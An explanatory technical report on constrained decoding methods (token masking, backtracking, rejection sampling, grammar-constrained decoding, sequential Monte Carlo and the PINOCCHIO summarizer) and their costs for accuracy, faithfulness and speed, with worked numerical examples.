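# Constrained decoding against false and unsafe text: methods, evidence and costs

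## How a language model writes, and where a check can intervene

Constrained decoding controls a language model's output without retraining the model. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, so a second program can inspect the possible continuations at each step and remove those that break a rule. Some rules are exact, such as requiring the output to be valid JSON, a common data format. Others are loose, such as requiring that a summary not contradict its article or that a chatbot not explain how to build a weapon. This report mainly covers the loose rules. It also covers some related methods that check a finished draft and then repair or discard it.

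The technique developed in machine translation. Hokamp and Liu's *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (2017) changed the search procedure so that words chosen by a user had to appear in the output. *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016) did much the same for image captions. By the time of *ParaBank* (2019), a collection of machine-generated paraphrases, the technique also accepted negative constraints, which are words that must not appear.

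### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Given a prefix (the part of the output written so far), it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text $y$ in response to an input $x$ is the product of the steps,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

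where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before it. Nothing in this product refers to whether $y$ is true. Decoding is the procedure that turns the probabilities into text.

Suppose a model has to summarise a source text in which a historian wrote that a bridge opened in 1937. The prefix is "The bridge opened in", and the model's probabilities for the next token are 0.5 for "1936", 0.3 for "1937" and 0.2 for "the". (The numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens.)

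Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it writes "1936" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "1936" half the time. Most systems adjust these probabilities before drawing, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution; a temperature of 0.5 raises "1936" from 50% to about 66%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens; with k = 2, "the" drops out and "1936" rises to 62.5%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. These settings trade variety against coherence, and in this example the temperature and top-k settings both make the wrong year, 1936, more likely.

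Hokamp and Liu explain that greedy choices can be good locally but bad overall, and that scoring every possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^T$ texts of length $T$. Beam search instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable prefixes, extends each by every token, and again keeps the most probable. With a beam of two, it keeps the prefixes ending in "1936" and "1937" and drops the one ending in "the". If a full stop follows either year with probability 0.9, the two finished continuations score 0.45 and 0.27, so the search returns the false one, "1936". A more exhaustive search would not help. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that when researchers computed the most probable output of a translation model exactly, it was often the empty string.

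### A prefix is not yet a statement

A check needs a predicate, a yes-or-no test, and a checker, the program or model that computes it. The complete sentence "The bridge opened in 1937." is easy to test against the source. The prefix "The bridge opened in the" is not yet true or false, because the model may continue with "year 1937", "year 1936" or "early twentieth century", making the sentence true, false or vague. A test on a prefix therefore has to determine whether the text can still end acceptably, or how likely it is to do so (the tree-search methods described later estimate this likelihood). Even after "year 1936", the sentence could still turn out true if it continued "according to an old guidebook that has the year wrong".

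### Five places to act

The earliest intervention is masking. Software sets the probability of "1936" to zero and divides the rest by what remains, which leaves 0.6 for "1937" and 0.4 for "the". The false token can no longer appear at this position. But the model now takes the vague route twice as often as before, and that route can still arrive at "the year 1936". (Masking also distorts the odds among whole texts, which the section on grammar checks takes up.)

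Masks act on tokens, while the rules people care about concern words and claims. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for removing stock phrases that language models overuse, gives the example of a vocabulary that splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", so that banning "cat" blocks every word that begins with that token. Similarly, if a vocabulary split "1936" into "193" and "6", masking "193" would remove the right year along with the wrong one. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian for "for" and "the", and the resulting mask covered 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions.

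In beam search, the checker can instead prune, removing a whole prefix from the beam once a violation is complete. In the bridge example, it removes the prefix ending in "1936" and keeps the one ending in "1937". Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, compared pruning after any fragment of a forbidden word with pruning after the complete word. Waiting for the complete word worked better for translations far from the original. They also found that forbidden words can return in other forms. In a related setup, with a Czech translation model trained to obey a list of banned words, 9% of the banned words reappeared exactly, and 34% did when other inflected forms were counted. Similarly, a ban on "1936" would not catch "nineteen thirty-six".

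Backtracking checks text after the model has written it. Once the model has produced "The bridge opened in the year 1936", for example, the checker has a complete claim to judge. If it fails the check, software deletes the text back to an earlier point and generates again from there, usually with the offending token suppressed. Because the check waits for the whole pattern, it doesn't block the harmless words that a mask would. Paech and colleagues tested both methods by banning up to 8,000 words and phrases. With a list that long, token bans lowered a Gemma model's writing score to 28 out of 100, while backtracking removed every banned pattern and scored higher than the unmodified model. However, frequent backtracking cut throughput by 69% to 96%.

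Two papers differ on whether backtracking has other drawbacks. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) conjectures that needless backtracking makes an imperfect model rewrite more text, giving it more chances to go wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) argues instead that, under a mathematical model of faulty checkers, occasional erasure can keep their errors from compounding. Both could be right, because the first claim is a guess about a particular code-writing model and the second is a result about a designed algorithm.

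The Taboo experiment compared masking, backtracking and a plain instruction. With no rule, 34.0% of the descriptions by Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, avoided the forbidden words. The instruction raised this to 91.2%, backtracking to 96.4% and masking to 98.5%. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the instruction worked best. With reasoning switched on, it reached 97.4%, against 92.3% for masking and 87.1% for backtracking. Nearly all the remaining failures under masking and backtracking occurred because the model used the word it was supposed to describe, which the filters did not block because it was not on the forbidden list. Filtering did not make the descriptions worse. In a small trial, human players guessed the word from 38% of the filtered descriptions and from 23% of those written under instruction alone.

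A checker can also wait for the finished text and have the model start over if the text fails, which is called rejection sampling. Suppose half of the drafts that begin with "the" are true and half are false, leaving the vague ones aside. Then 40% of all drafts are true, and a perfect checker will need 2.5 drafts on average to find one that passes. As Welleck and colleagues note, this procedure is not guaranteed to stop. Best-of-N always stops because it generates N drafts, scores them all and returns the best one, even if none is true. With four drafts in this example, there is a 13% chance (0.6 to the fourth power) that all of them are false. The reader then gets the highest-scoring false draft, unless the system also has a minimum score below which it declines to answer.

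Finally, software can delete part of the finished text. It would cut the first sentence from the draft "The bridge opened in 1936. It carries two lanes of traffic." Deletion takes little compute and requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the reader loses the date, even though the source contained it, and "It" no longer refers to anything.

### Vetoes and penalties

Most of the interventions above can be either hard vetoes, which make the forbidden continuation impossible, or soft penalties, which only make it less likely. The sampler of Paech and colleagues multiplies the probability of an offending token by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. At $s = 0.1$ the probability of "1936" falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and after rescaling the three options have probabilities of about 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. Setting $s = 1$ effectively eliminates the token. Paech and colleagues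 argue for the soft version on the grounds that a general ban on an overused word like "tapestry" should not block it when someone asks for an essay about tapestries.

The argument works poorly for facts. A soft penalty can let through words the checker rejects if the model gives them a high enough probability. This is useful if the checker is often wrong, but in the bridge example the model gives a high probability to a false answer. Penalties are also hard to tune. In a harsh test, Jon and colleagues banned every content word of a first translation to force a paraphrase. At the strongest penalty they tried on complete words, 30% of the banned words still appeared, and the translation score, which measures overlap with human translations, had already fallen from 46.5 to 26.8.

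### The two errors of a checker

An imperfect checker makes two kinds of error. It passes some bad text (a false pass, called a false positive in the technical literature) and blocks some good text (a false block).

False passes put a ceiling on regeneration. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that drawing more drafts cannot lower the probability that a passing draft is wrong. More attempts only make it likelier that something passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of bad texts among those that pass as

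$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that a draft is good, $\epsilon$ the rate at which the checker passes bad drafts, and $\rho$ the overall pass rate. Take a checker that passes 10% of false drafts and blocks 20% of true ones. In the bridge example $\alpha$ is 0.4, so 38% of drafts pass and about 16% of those are false. For an obscurer bridge, where only one draft in twenty is true, 13.5% of drafts pass and 70% of those are false. The second case also takes about seven attempts instead of two or three, so a long run of failures before a pass is itself a reason to distrust the pass.

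Stroebl and colleagues let models generate code until it passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on the result. Weaker models produced more false passes, meaning code that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. With a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often fewer than ten, even if computing was free. It could be zero when the penalty for a bug outweighed the benefit of a correct program. Any test for truth in prose is less clear-cut than a programming test, so there is little reason to expect better results in prose.

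How much harm a false block does depends on the intervention. With regeneration, the system can draw again, which is why Stroebl and colleagues treat the error as the lesser problem. A false block does more harm with a mask. If the checker rightly blocks "1936" but wrongly blocks "1937", only "the" remains, with probability 1. With deletion, the reader loses a true sentence without being told.

### Faithfulness, truth and safety

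A checker might test whether text is faithful, meaning that a given source text supports it, or factually true, meaning that it agrees with the world. If the historian in the example got the year wrong and the bridge opened in 1936, "1937" is faithful to the source but false. If the source never names the architect and the model adds the right name, the addition is unfaithful even though it is true.

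The distinction goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, whose annotators compared one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article did not mention. Such correct additions were rare. More than 70% of the machine summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that more than half of the unsupported entities (names, places and the like) were factually correct. The two counts use different units, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the rate of true additions clearly varies a lot. This rate matters because a faithfulness checker blocks every true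 addition. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluation, where a labeller that flags every unsupported claim will count correct elaborations as errors when the goal was truth.

The word "hallucination" covers both failures, which has caused much confusion. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides it into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes keeping "hallucination" for text that conflicts with the input or the training data, and using "factuality" when text is judged against the real world.

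Safety is separate from faithfulness and truth. If the source includes an engineer's accurate account of which cables to cut to bring the bridge down, a summary that repeats it is faithful and true, but a safety checker should still block it. The wrong opening year is harmless, so a safety checker need not block it.

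## Grammar checks for code and data

The grammar of a programming language or data format is a finite set of rules that determines whether a text is valid. Software can use the same rules to check whether a prefix could still become valid. A correct implementation therefore never accepts an invalid text or blocks a valid one. This is the most favourable case for constrained decoding, but masking still changes which valid texts the model writes, and a valid text can be wrong.

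### How a parser computes the mask

Suppose the model has to report the bridge's opening year as a JSON record, and the grammar allows only an opening brace, the field name "opened", a colon, a whole number and a closing brace, in that order. The right answer is `{"opened":1937}`. At the first step, the mask leaves only tokens that could begin such a record. After the colon, it leaves tokens that start with a digit. After `{"opened":193`, the next character may be another digit or the closing brace, and after the closing brace only the end-of-text token remains. The grammar also accepts wrong answers such as `{"opened":1936}` and `{"opened":193}`.

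A list of positions is enough for a record this simple. Most formats allow nested brackets, however, and the software needs memory to track them. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) describes the usual method, a pushdown automaton, which has a finite set of states and a stack. When one grammar rule calls another, the automaton puts a return address on the stack and removes it when the inner rule is complete, so the stack records which brackets are still open. The mask allows a token if the automaton can still reach an accepting end after processing the token's characters. It allows the end-of-text token only when the text so far is complete and valid. Every text the model finishes is therefore valid, although a length limit can still cut a text off partway.

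Tokens complicate this because they rarely line up with the symbols of the grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trace the expression `(bvand s t)` in a small language for operations on strings of bits. Three of its operators, `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, begin with "bv". A model may write "b" and "v" as two separate tokens. The parser works on completed symbols, so its state has not changed since the opening bracket. A separate lexer tracks the unfinished symbol character by character. After "bv", it allows tokens starting with "a", "l" or "o", and the mask removes tokens such as "x".

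Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language always produce the same mask of allowed tokens, but the way a grammar is written affects the speed. If a grammar defines a string as one letter followed by a shorter string, the parser does a constant amount of bookkeeping per letter. If it defines a string as two shorter strings joined together, there are many ways to split the same text, and the work of a parser that records them all grows with the cube of the text's length. Widely used tools such as XGrammar and Outlines reduce the work done during generation by preparing much of the mask, or the automaton behind it, in advance.

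### Why masking distorts the model's choices

A mask guarantees a valid text, but it also changes how often the model writes each valid text. Özgü and colleagues show this with an example adapted from earlier work. A model writes strings of five bits, and all 32 strings are equally probable. The grammar accepts 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Removing the invalid strings without changing the relative probabilities of the rest would give each valid string a probability of 1/17.

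Masking gives a different result. At the first step the mask allows both bits, since each can begin a valid string, so the model writes 0 half the time. After a first 0, the mask allows only 0 for the remaining four steps. The string 00000 therefore appears half the time, 8.5 times as often as it should, and each of the other sixteen strings appears once in 32 draws.

The target is global conditioning, which takes the model's probabilities for whole texts, discards the invalid texts and rescales the rest once. Masking conditions locally by rescaling at every step, so a prefix keeps its full probability even if nearly all of its continuations are invalid. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model writes two letters, each A or B, and the only forbidden text is AA. The model starts with A half the time and then follows it with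 B only once in 10,000 cases. Global conditioning would produce AB about once in 10,000 texts, but masking produces it half the time because B is the only letter allowed after A.

The same thing happens with real models. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model translate English into glosses, the capitalised written labels for signs in a sign language. In one example, the model gave "THE" a probability of 0.82 as the first token. The grammar then allowed only glosses beginning with those letters, and the model had to complete "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens to which it gave almost no probability. The same problem occurred again later in the sentence. Melcer and colleagues asked a Mistral model to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. With the letter masked, the model wrote of "computionl modeles" and "the workings of the brn".

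*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the distortion using total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the five-bit example it is 0.44. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. It reached 0.996 for strings of nested brackets, an extreme case because the model had only about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string without a mask.

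How much this distortion matters depends on the use. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) studies program fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. A sampler that writes the same odd but valid input half the time is a poor source of variety. Someone who needs a single database query may not notice the distortion unless it makes the query worse.

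### Weighting each token by its future validity

The correction is simple to state. Let $\Phi(y)$ be the future validity of a candidate token $y$: the probability that the prefix followed by $y$ ends in a valid text if the model continues it without a mask. Global conditioning then chooses the next token with probability

$$p^{*}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\Phi(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,\Phi(y')}$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for the token. In the five-bit example, a string that starts with 1 is always valid, so $\Phi(1) = 1$. A string that starts with 0 is valid only if the model goes on to write four more zeros, so $\Phi(0) = 1/16$. The weights are 1/2 and 1/32, and after rescaling, 0 has a probability of 1/17, as it should.

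Masking is equivalent to setting $\Phi$ to 1 for every allowed token. Nie and colleagues show that this gives the right distribution only when all the allowed tokens have the same future validity. That is nearly true of a form with fixed fields and free choices between equally safe values, but not of a language with deep nesting, where one extra bracket can make a valid ending much less likely.

Computing $\Phi$ exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for general grammars, which means it is at least as hard as the hardest problems of counting solutions in the class #P. Computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for those problems. The result holds even if a trivial model with fixed token frequencies replaces the language model. Small or regular languages are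 exceptions, because software can work backwards from the valid endings.

An approximation of future validity must be most accurate when average future validity is low, which is also when it is hardest to make. If the average over the allowed tokens is $\bar\Phi$ and every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the total variation distance from the right next-token distribution is at most $\delta/(\bar\Phi - \delta)$. With $\bar\Phi = 0.5$, an error of 0.005 gives a bound of about 0.01, so it hardly matters. With $\bar\Phi = 0.01$, the same error gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1. An estimate that took little compute and looked one token ahead reduced the distortion on nested brackets by 14%, but made it worse on some of the JSON formats. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict future validity from the state of the parser.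 The tree-search methods below use a similar idea.

### Remembering dead ends: ASAp

Rejection sampling generates whole texts without a mask and keeps only those that pass the check. It doesn't need the estimate, and the texts it keeps have exactly the right distribution, but it can take an enormous number of attempts. Melcer and colleagues point out that if each token has a probability $p$ of introducing an error, a text of $d$ tokens needs $1/(1-p)^d$ attempts on average. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 7 attempts for 200 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 500 test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 fitted the grammar.

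In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). The method starts by treating every prefix as if its future validity were 1. Whenever sampling uncovers an invalid continuation, ASAp subtracts that continuation's probability from all the prefixes that lead to it, so that later draws avoid it.

In the version of the method that Melcer and colleagues describe, the sampler starts without a mask, so in the five-bit example it writes 0 first half the time. If it then reaches 01, which cannot begin a valid string, it removes every string that begins with 01. This takes away half the probability behind the first 0, so the chance of starting with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it then finds the dead ends 001, 0001 and 00001 in turn, the chance falls to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17.

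Four discoveries are enough here, but a real grammar has far more dead ends. Anaya Gonzalez, Park and colleagues report that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to approach the right distribution. On the SQLite scripts, 100 samples from ASAp were further from that distribution than samples from plain masking. Özgü and colleagues timed both methods on four database queries. ASAp averaged about 80 seconds per query and masking about 4, even though the researchers had simplified one of the grammars so that ASAp would finish. With the full grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes.

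Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose a random walk through valid texts instead. Their program starts with a text written under a mask, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending under the same mask. It then accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the model's unmasked probability for each version with the probability of producing it under the mask. If the program rewrites five-bit strings from the beginning each time, it always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it with probability 1/16, which cancels the mask's bias. Every intermediate text is valid, so the user can stop at any time. In their tests, the samples came closer to the target distribution than those from masking or ASAp, and fuzzers that started from these samples reached more of the tested programs' code.

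### Several drafts in parallel: sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distribution while the text is still unfinished. It develops several drafts in parallel, which the literature calls particles, and gives each a weight. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token, drawn under the grammar mask.
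2. Multiply the draft's weight by $Z$, the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before masking.
3. Resample: draw a new set of drafts from the old one, with chances in proportion to the weights. Promising drafts may then continue in several copies, and weak ones tend to disappear. To save effort, the software skips this step while the weights are still fairly even.

A low $Z$ is a sign that the mask is forcing the model to produce text it would rarely write otherwise. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model that has written "a 30-yr fixed mortg" hasn't broken the rule, but it must now end the word there, and it gives very little probability to any token that does so.

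In the five-bit example, suppose five of ten drafts start with 0. At each of the next four steps, the model puts only half its probability on the allowed token, so the weight of each of these drafts halves four times, to 1/16. The five drafts that start with 1 keep a weight of 1. The share of the total weight on 00000 is therefore (5/16) / (5 + 5/16) = 1/17.

The method can detect a bad start only after drafts have taken it, so it needs other drafts that started differently. With ten drafts, the chance that all of them start with 0 is about one in a thousand, and if they do, no weighting can bring back the other strings. With a single draft, the weights have no effect. But the weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. For database queries, Loula and colleagues checked whether each column in the draft belonged to one of the tables being queried.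 For Python, they ran the part of the program written so far.

### Sampling without testing the whole vocabulary

Building a mask requires checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, at every step. Software can do many of these checks in advance for a grammar, but not for an arbitrary program, such as a chemistry library that validates molecules. Lipkin and colleagues therefore apply rejection sampling to single tokens. The simplest form draws a token from the model's distribution, tests it and tries again if it fails. The accepted tokens have exactly the distribution that a mask would give, and the average number of draws is $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. That is 1.1 draws if $Z$ is 90%, but 100 if it is 1%, and most of those 100 draws repeat tokens that have already failed.

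Adaptive rejection sampling removes each token that fails, so it never draws the same failure twice. Suppose the allowed tokens have a total probability $Z$ of 0.01, one forbidden token has a probability of 0.9 and nine others have 0.01 each. Plain rejection needs 100 draws on average. The adaptive version will probably draw and remove the dominant token first, then about half of the nine others before it draws an allowed token, for an average of 6.5 draws in all. Forbidden tokens slow it down significantly only if they are at least about as probable as all the allowed tokens together, and there are usually few of these.

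Sequential Monte Carlo also needs $Z$ for its weights, and a sampler that tests only a few tokens cannot compute it exactly. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling estimates it along the way:

1. Draw and test tokens, deleting each one that fails, until one passes. That token goes into the text.
2. Add up the model's original probabilities for the tokens that failed. Call the sum $\psi$.
3. Continue drawing from the tokens not yet deleted until one passes again. This second token, which may be the same as the first, serves only for the estimate.
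4. With $n$ the number of failures in both rounds together, estimate $Z$ as

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

In the earlier sentence about the bridge, the model gave 0.5 to "1936", 0.3 to "1937" and 0.2 to "the". If the rule bans only "1936", the true $Z$ is 0.5. Half the time, the first draw is "1936", which fails. Nothing else can fail, so the estimate is 0.5/2, or 0.25. A quarter of the time, the first draw passes and "1936" comes up in the second round, so the estimate is 0.5. In the remaining quarter, nothing fails and the estimate is 1. Weighted by how often they occur, these estimates average 0.5, the true $Z$. A single estimate may be far from $Z$, but the weights in sequential Monte Carlo only have to be correct on average.

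### Speed and accuracy in practice

Lipkin and colleagues tested the method with 8-billion-parameter Llama models on five tasks. The "local constraint" is adaptive rejection without correction, and it draws from the same distribution as a mask. The "corrected sampler" adds the estimate of $Z$ and runs sequential Monte Carlo with five drafts. For comparison, they had the model write ten complete texts without constraint and kept the valid ones. The table gives accuracy, with seconds per example in brackets.

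| Task | No constraint | Local constraint | Ten texts, keep the valid | Corrected sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database queries | 0.530 (0.79) | 0.569 (1.07) | 0.600 (2.76) | 0.608 (5.33) |
| JSON documents | 0.683 (2.37) | 0.781 (3.78) | 0.845 (6.24) | 0.903 (10.51) |
| Planning goals | 0.032 (1.07) | 0.180 (0.77) | 0.205 (4.55) | 0.528 (2.62) |
| Molecules | 0.150 (0.52) | 0.568 (0.58) | 0.539 (1.96) | 0.568 (1.52) |
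| Text patterns | 0.570 (0.10) | 0.993 (0.13) | 0.781 (0.28) | 0.990 (0.36) |

"Accuracy" means something different in each row. For SQL, it is the share of queries that return the right results when run on a test database. For JSON, it is only the share of documents that fit the required schema, which specifies the fields a document must have and the type of each value. For molecules, it is a score for how closely they resemble drugs.

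Full masking was practical only for the text patterns, where it took 6.91 seconds per example. Adaptive rejection was about 50 times faster and just as accurate. In most steps, the sampler tested only two or three tokens, because the model's most likely tokens were usually valid. The filter therefore needs less computation when the model already follows the format well.

The correction improved accuracy in the first three rows but not in the last two. Lipkin and colleagues explain that for molecules and text patterns the local check is exact, meaning it accepts a prefix only if some valid text begins that way. The JSON check detects some schema violations only when the document is complete, so a draft can pass every local test and still have no valid ending. Sequential Monte Carlo helps in this case because it keeps other drafts in progress. Its advantage on SQL is small. Writing ten queries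 and keeping the valid ones gave 0.600 in about half the time, and the two results' confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

Loula and colleagues also found that correcting the weights brought modest gains in SQL and the other code-like tasks they tried. They suggest that masking may do less damage in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

A more faithful sampler can do worse than greedy decoding, the crudest method. Tuccio and colleagues compared several decoders on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, all constrained by a grammar. On sign-language glosses, greedy decoding scored 0.339 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts scored 0.236. On a test of finding names in news text, sequential Monte Carlo did better, scoring 0.578 against 0.434 for greedy decoding. Their version of sequential Monte Carlo also weighted the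 drafts by task-specific scores, such as whether the names occurred in the source, so correcting for the grammar may not be the cause of the poor result on glosses.

The correction could plausibly hurt sometimes, though, because global conditioning restores the model's own preferences among valid texts, and a weak model may prefer the wrong ones. In the sentence with the "THEREFORE-DESC" trap, beam search avoided the trap but replaced three content words with the generic gloss "X". The model gave this output almost the same probability per token as the correct translation, although the output's BLEU score was 11 out of 100. Tuccio and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model so that its preferences suit the grammar. With greedy decoding, the retrained model scored 0.554 on the glosses.

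### Valid queries, wrong answers

A query can be valid SQL and still return the wrong result. The grammar constraint raised SQL accuracy from 53.0% to 56.9%, so more than four queries in ten were still wrong. For example, a query that counts the concerts in each city is valid, but it is the wrong answer to a question about the concerts in each stadium. In experiments by Loula and colleagues, the grammar raised SQL accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%. Correcting the weights raised it to 59.7%, and adding resampling and the check on table columns raised it to 62.0%.

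Checking what the output does can improve accuracy much more than checking its syntax. In their Python test, Loula and colleagues used no grammar because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model already wrote grammatical Python, yet only 21.3% of its programs were correct. Running the unfinished programs on a test case and dropping those that raised errors, together with resampling, increased this to 40.7%. On the planning task, where the model has to state a goal in a formal language, a syntax check raised accuracy from 6.3% to 8.6%. A simulation that tested whether a known correct plan achieved the stated goal raised it to about 40%. Users may not have the test case or the correct plan that these checks need.

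Output can also follow the grammar but omit required content. In the name-finding test, an empty field is always grammatical. When Tuccio and colleagues trained their model to prefer only outputs to which the original model gave a high probability, it left empty 24% of the fields that should have held a name, up from 9% before training.

Sellers of AI products can blur the difference between a well-formed answer and a correct one. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in 2026, writes no free text. A program sends it a description of a situation and some questions with fixed types of answer, and Jev returns answers of those types with probabilities attached (Dubois, 2026, *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya*). *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security* (Karo and ToxSec, 2026) disputes the slogan "Jev Can't Hallucinate" and warns that the model can be "confidently wrong". The slogan is true only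 in the sense that Jev, like a model under a grammar mask, cannot give an answer outside the allowed list, though it can still pick the wrong one. In Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), a test of 21 systems on 534 decisions, Jev came first on a ranking that also counts speed and cost, but its intelligence score of 90 was below the 97 of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Perplexity, Cloudflare and OpenAI have since released similar products, which are well suited to checking another model's text quickly. Such a checker still needs a cut-off between pass and fail, and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) reports that people often leave it at the default of 0.50 without testing whether that suits their task.

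## PINOCCHIO: a summarizer that vetoes words, backtracks or declines

A filter for faithfulness has to rely on indirect evidence, because a grammar cannot determine whether an article supports a statement. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for that evidence in numbers that a summarization model already computes as it generates text. Their program, PINOCCHIO, modifies beam search to remove words the source does not seem to support. If no acceptable word remains, it backtracks, and if backtracking doesn't help, it produces no summary.

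### Why summarizers guess

King and colleagues worked with BART, one of the strongest summarization models of the time, and XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. Each article's opening sentence is the reference summary, and the rest of the article is the source. Details that appear only in the opening sentence are therefore missing from the source, but the model is still trained to produce them.

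One article is about a footballer named Graham who had signed for Cheltenham Town. The reference summary gives his first name as Brian, calls him a striker and mentions a free transfer, but none of these details is in the source. BART's summary calls him "midfielder Scott Graham" and says he joined "on loan until the end of the season", although the source mentions a two-year contract.

BART had learned which details such a summary usually contains. In a sample of 43 summaries about player signings, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position. A model that has picked up this pattern will give a summary without a position a probability of only about 12%. King and colleagues show that a model that chooses the most probable summary will state a position whenever

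$$\max_{f} P(f \mid x) > P(\varnothing \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the source, $P(f \mid x)$ is the probability that the summary gives position $f$, and $P(\varnothing \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives none. If "midfielder" has a probability of 30%, it beats leaving the position out, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. The argument assumes that swapping in a more probable detail always makes the whole summary more probable, which is roughly but not strictly true.

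Some of the researchers' other evidence fits this account. In small samples checked by hand, about 18% of the words in XSum's reference summaries had no support in the source. The figure was 24% in their own dataset, where a model describes a scientific concept from research papers and the reference is the introduction to a Wikipedia article. It was under 2% in CNN/Daily Mail, a news collection whose summaries mostly follow the article. The researchers also wrote nine three-sentence reports of a fatal fire, with invented locations. All nine of BART's summaries made up something about the location, and eight added arrests or hospital treatment.

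### Eight ways for a word to pass

Most of PINOCCHIO's checks use attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the source contributes to the choice of the next token. For every step, the program finds the five passages of about ten tokens that receive the most attention. A candidate token then has eight ways to pass:

| | Evidence | The token passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidence | it is one of the model's top two choices and the entropy of the next-token probabilities is below a threshold |
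| 2 | Confidence | many of the model's top ten choices appear in the five passages (at least half as many as there are non-stopwords among the ten) |
| 3 | Attention | the passage with the most attention contains it |
| 4 | Attention | at least three of the five passages contain it |
| 5 | Attention | the passages that contain it have more than a third of the five passages' total attention |
| 6 | Attention | its meaning is close to that of a word in the passages, and it is neither capitalised nor a number |
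| 7 | Common word | it is a stopword, such as "the" or "of" |
| 8 | Common word | it is among the top five predictions of RoBERTa, a separate general-purpose language model |

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible tokens, and is zero when one token has all of it. Check 6 compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, and requires a cosine similarity above 0.15 (identical embeddings score 1).

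The program vetoes a token only if it fails every check. The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting about 20 samples from each dataset. They allowed an entropy of up to 1.0 on XSum and 0.75 on concept descriptions. They also switched off check 7 for XSum, so that stopwords could not contribute to a guess, and check 6 for concept descriptions, to keep the wording closer to the source.

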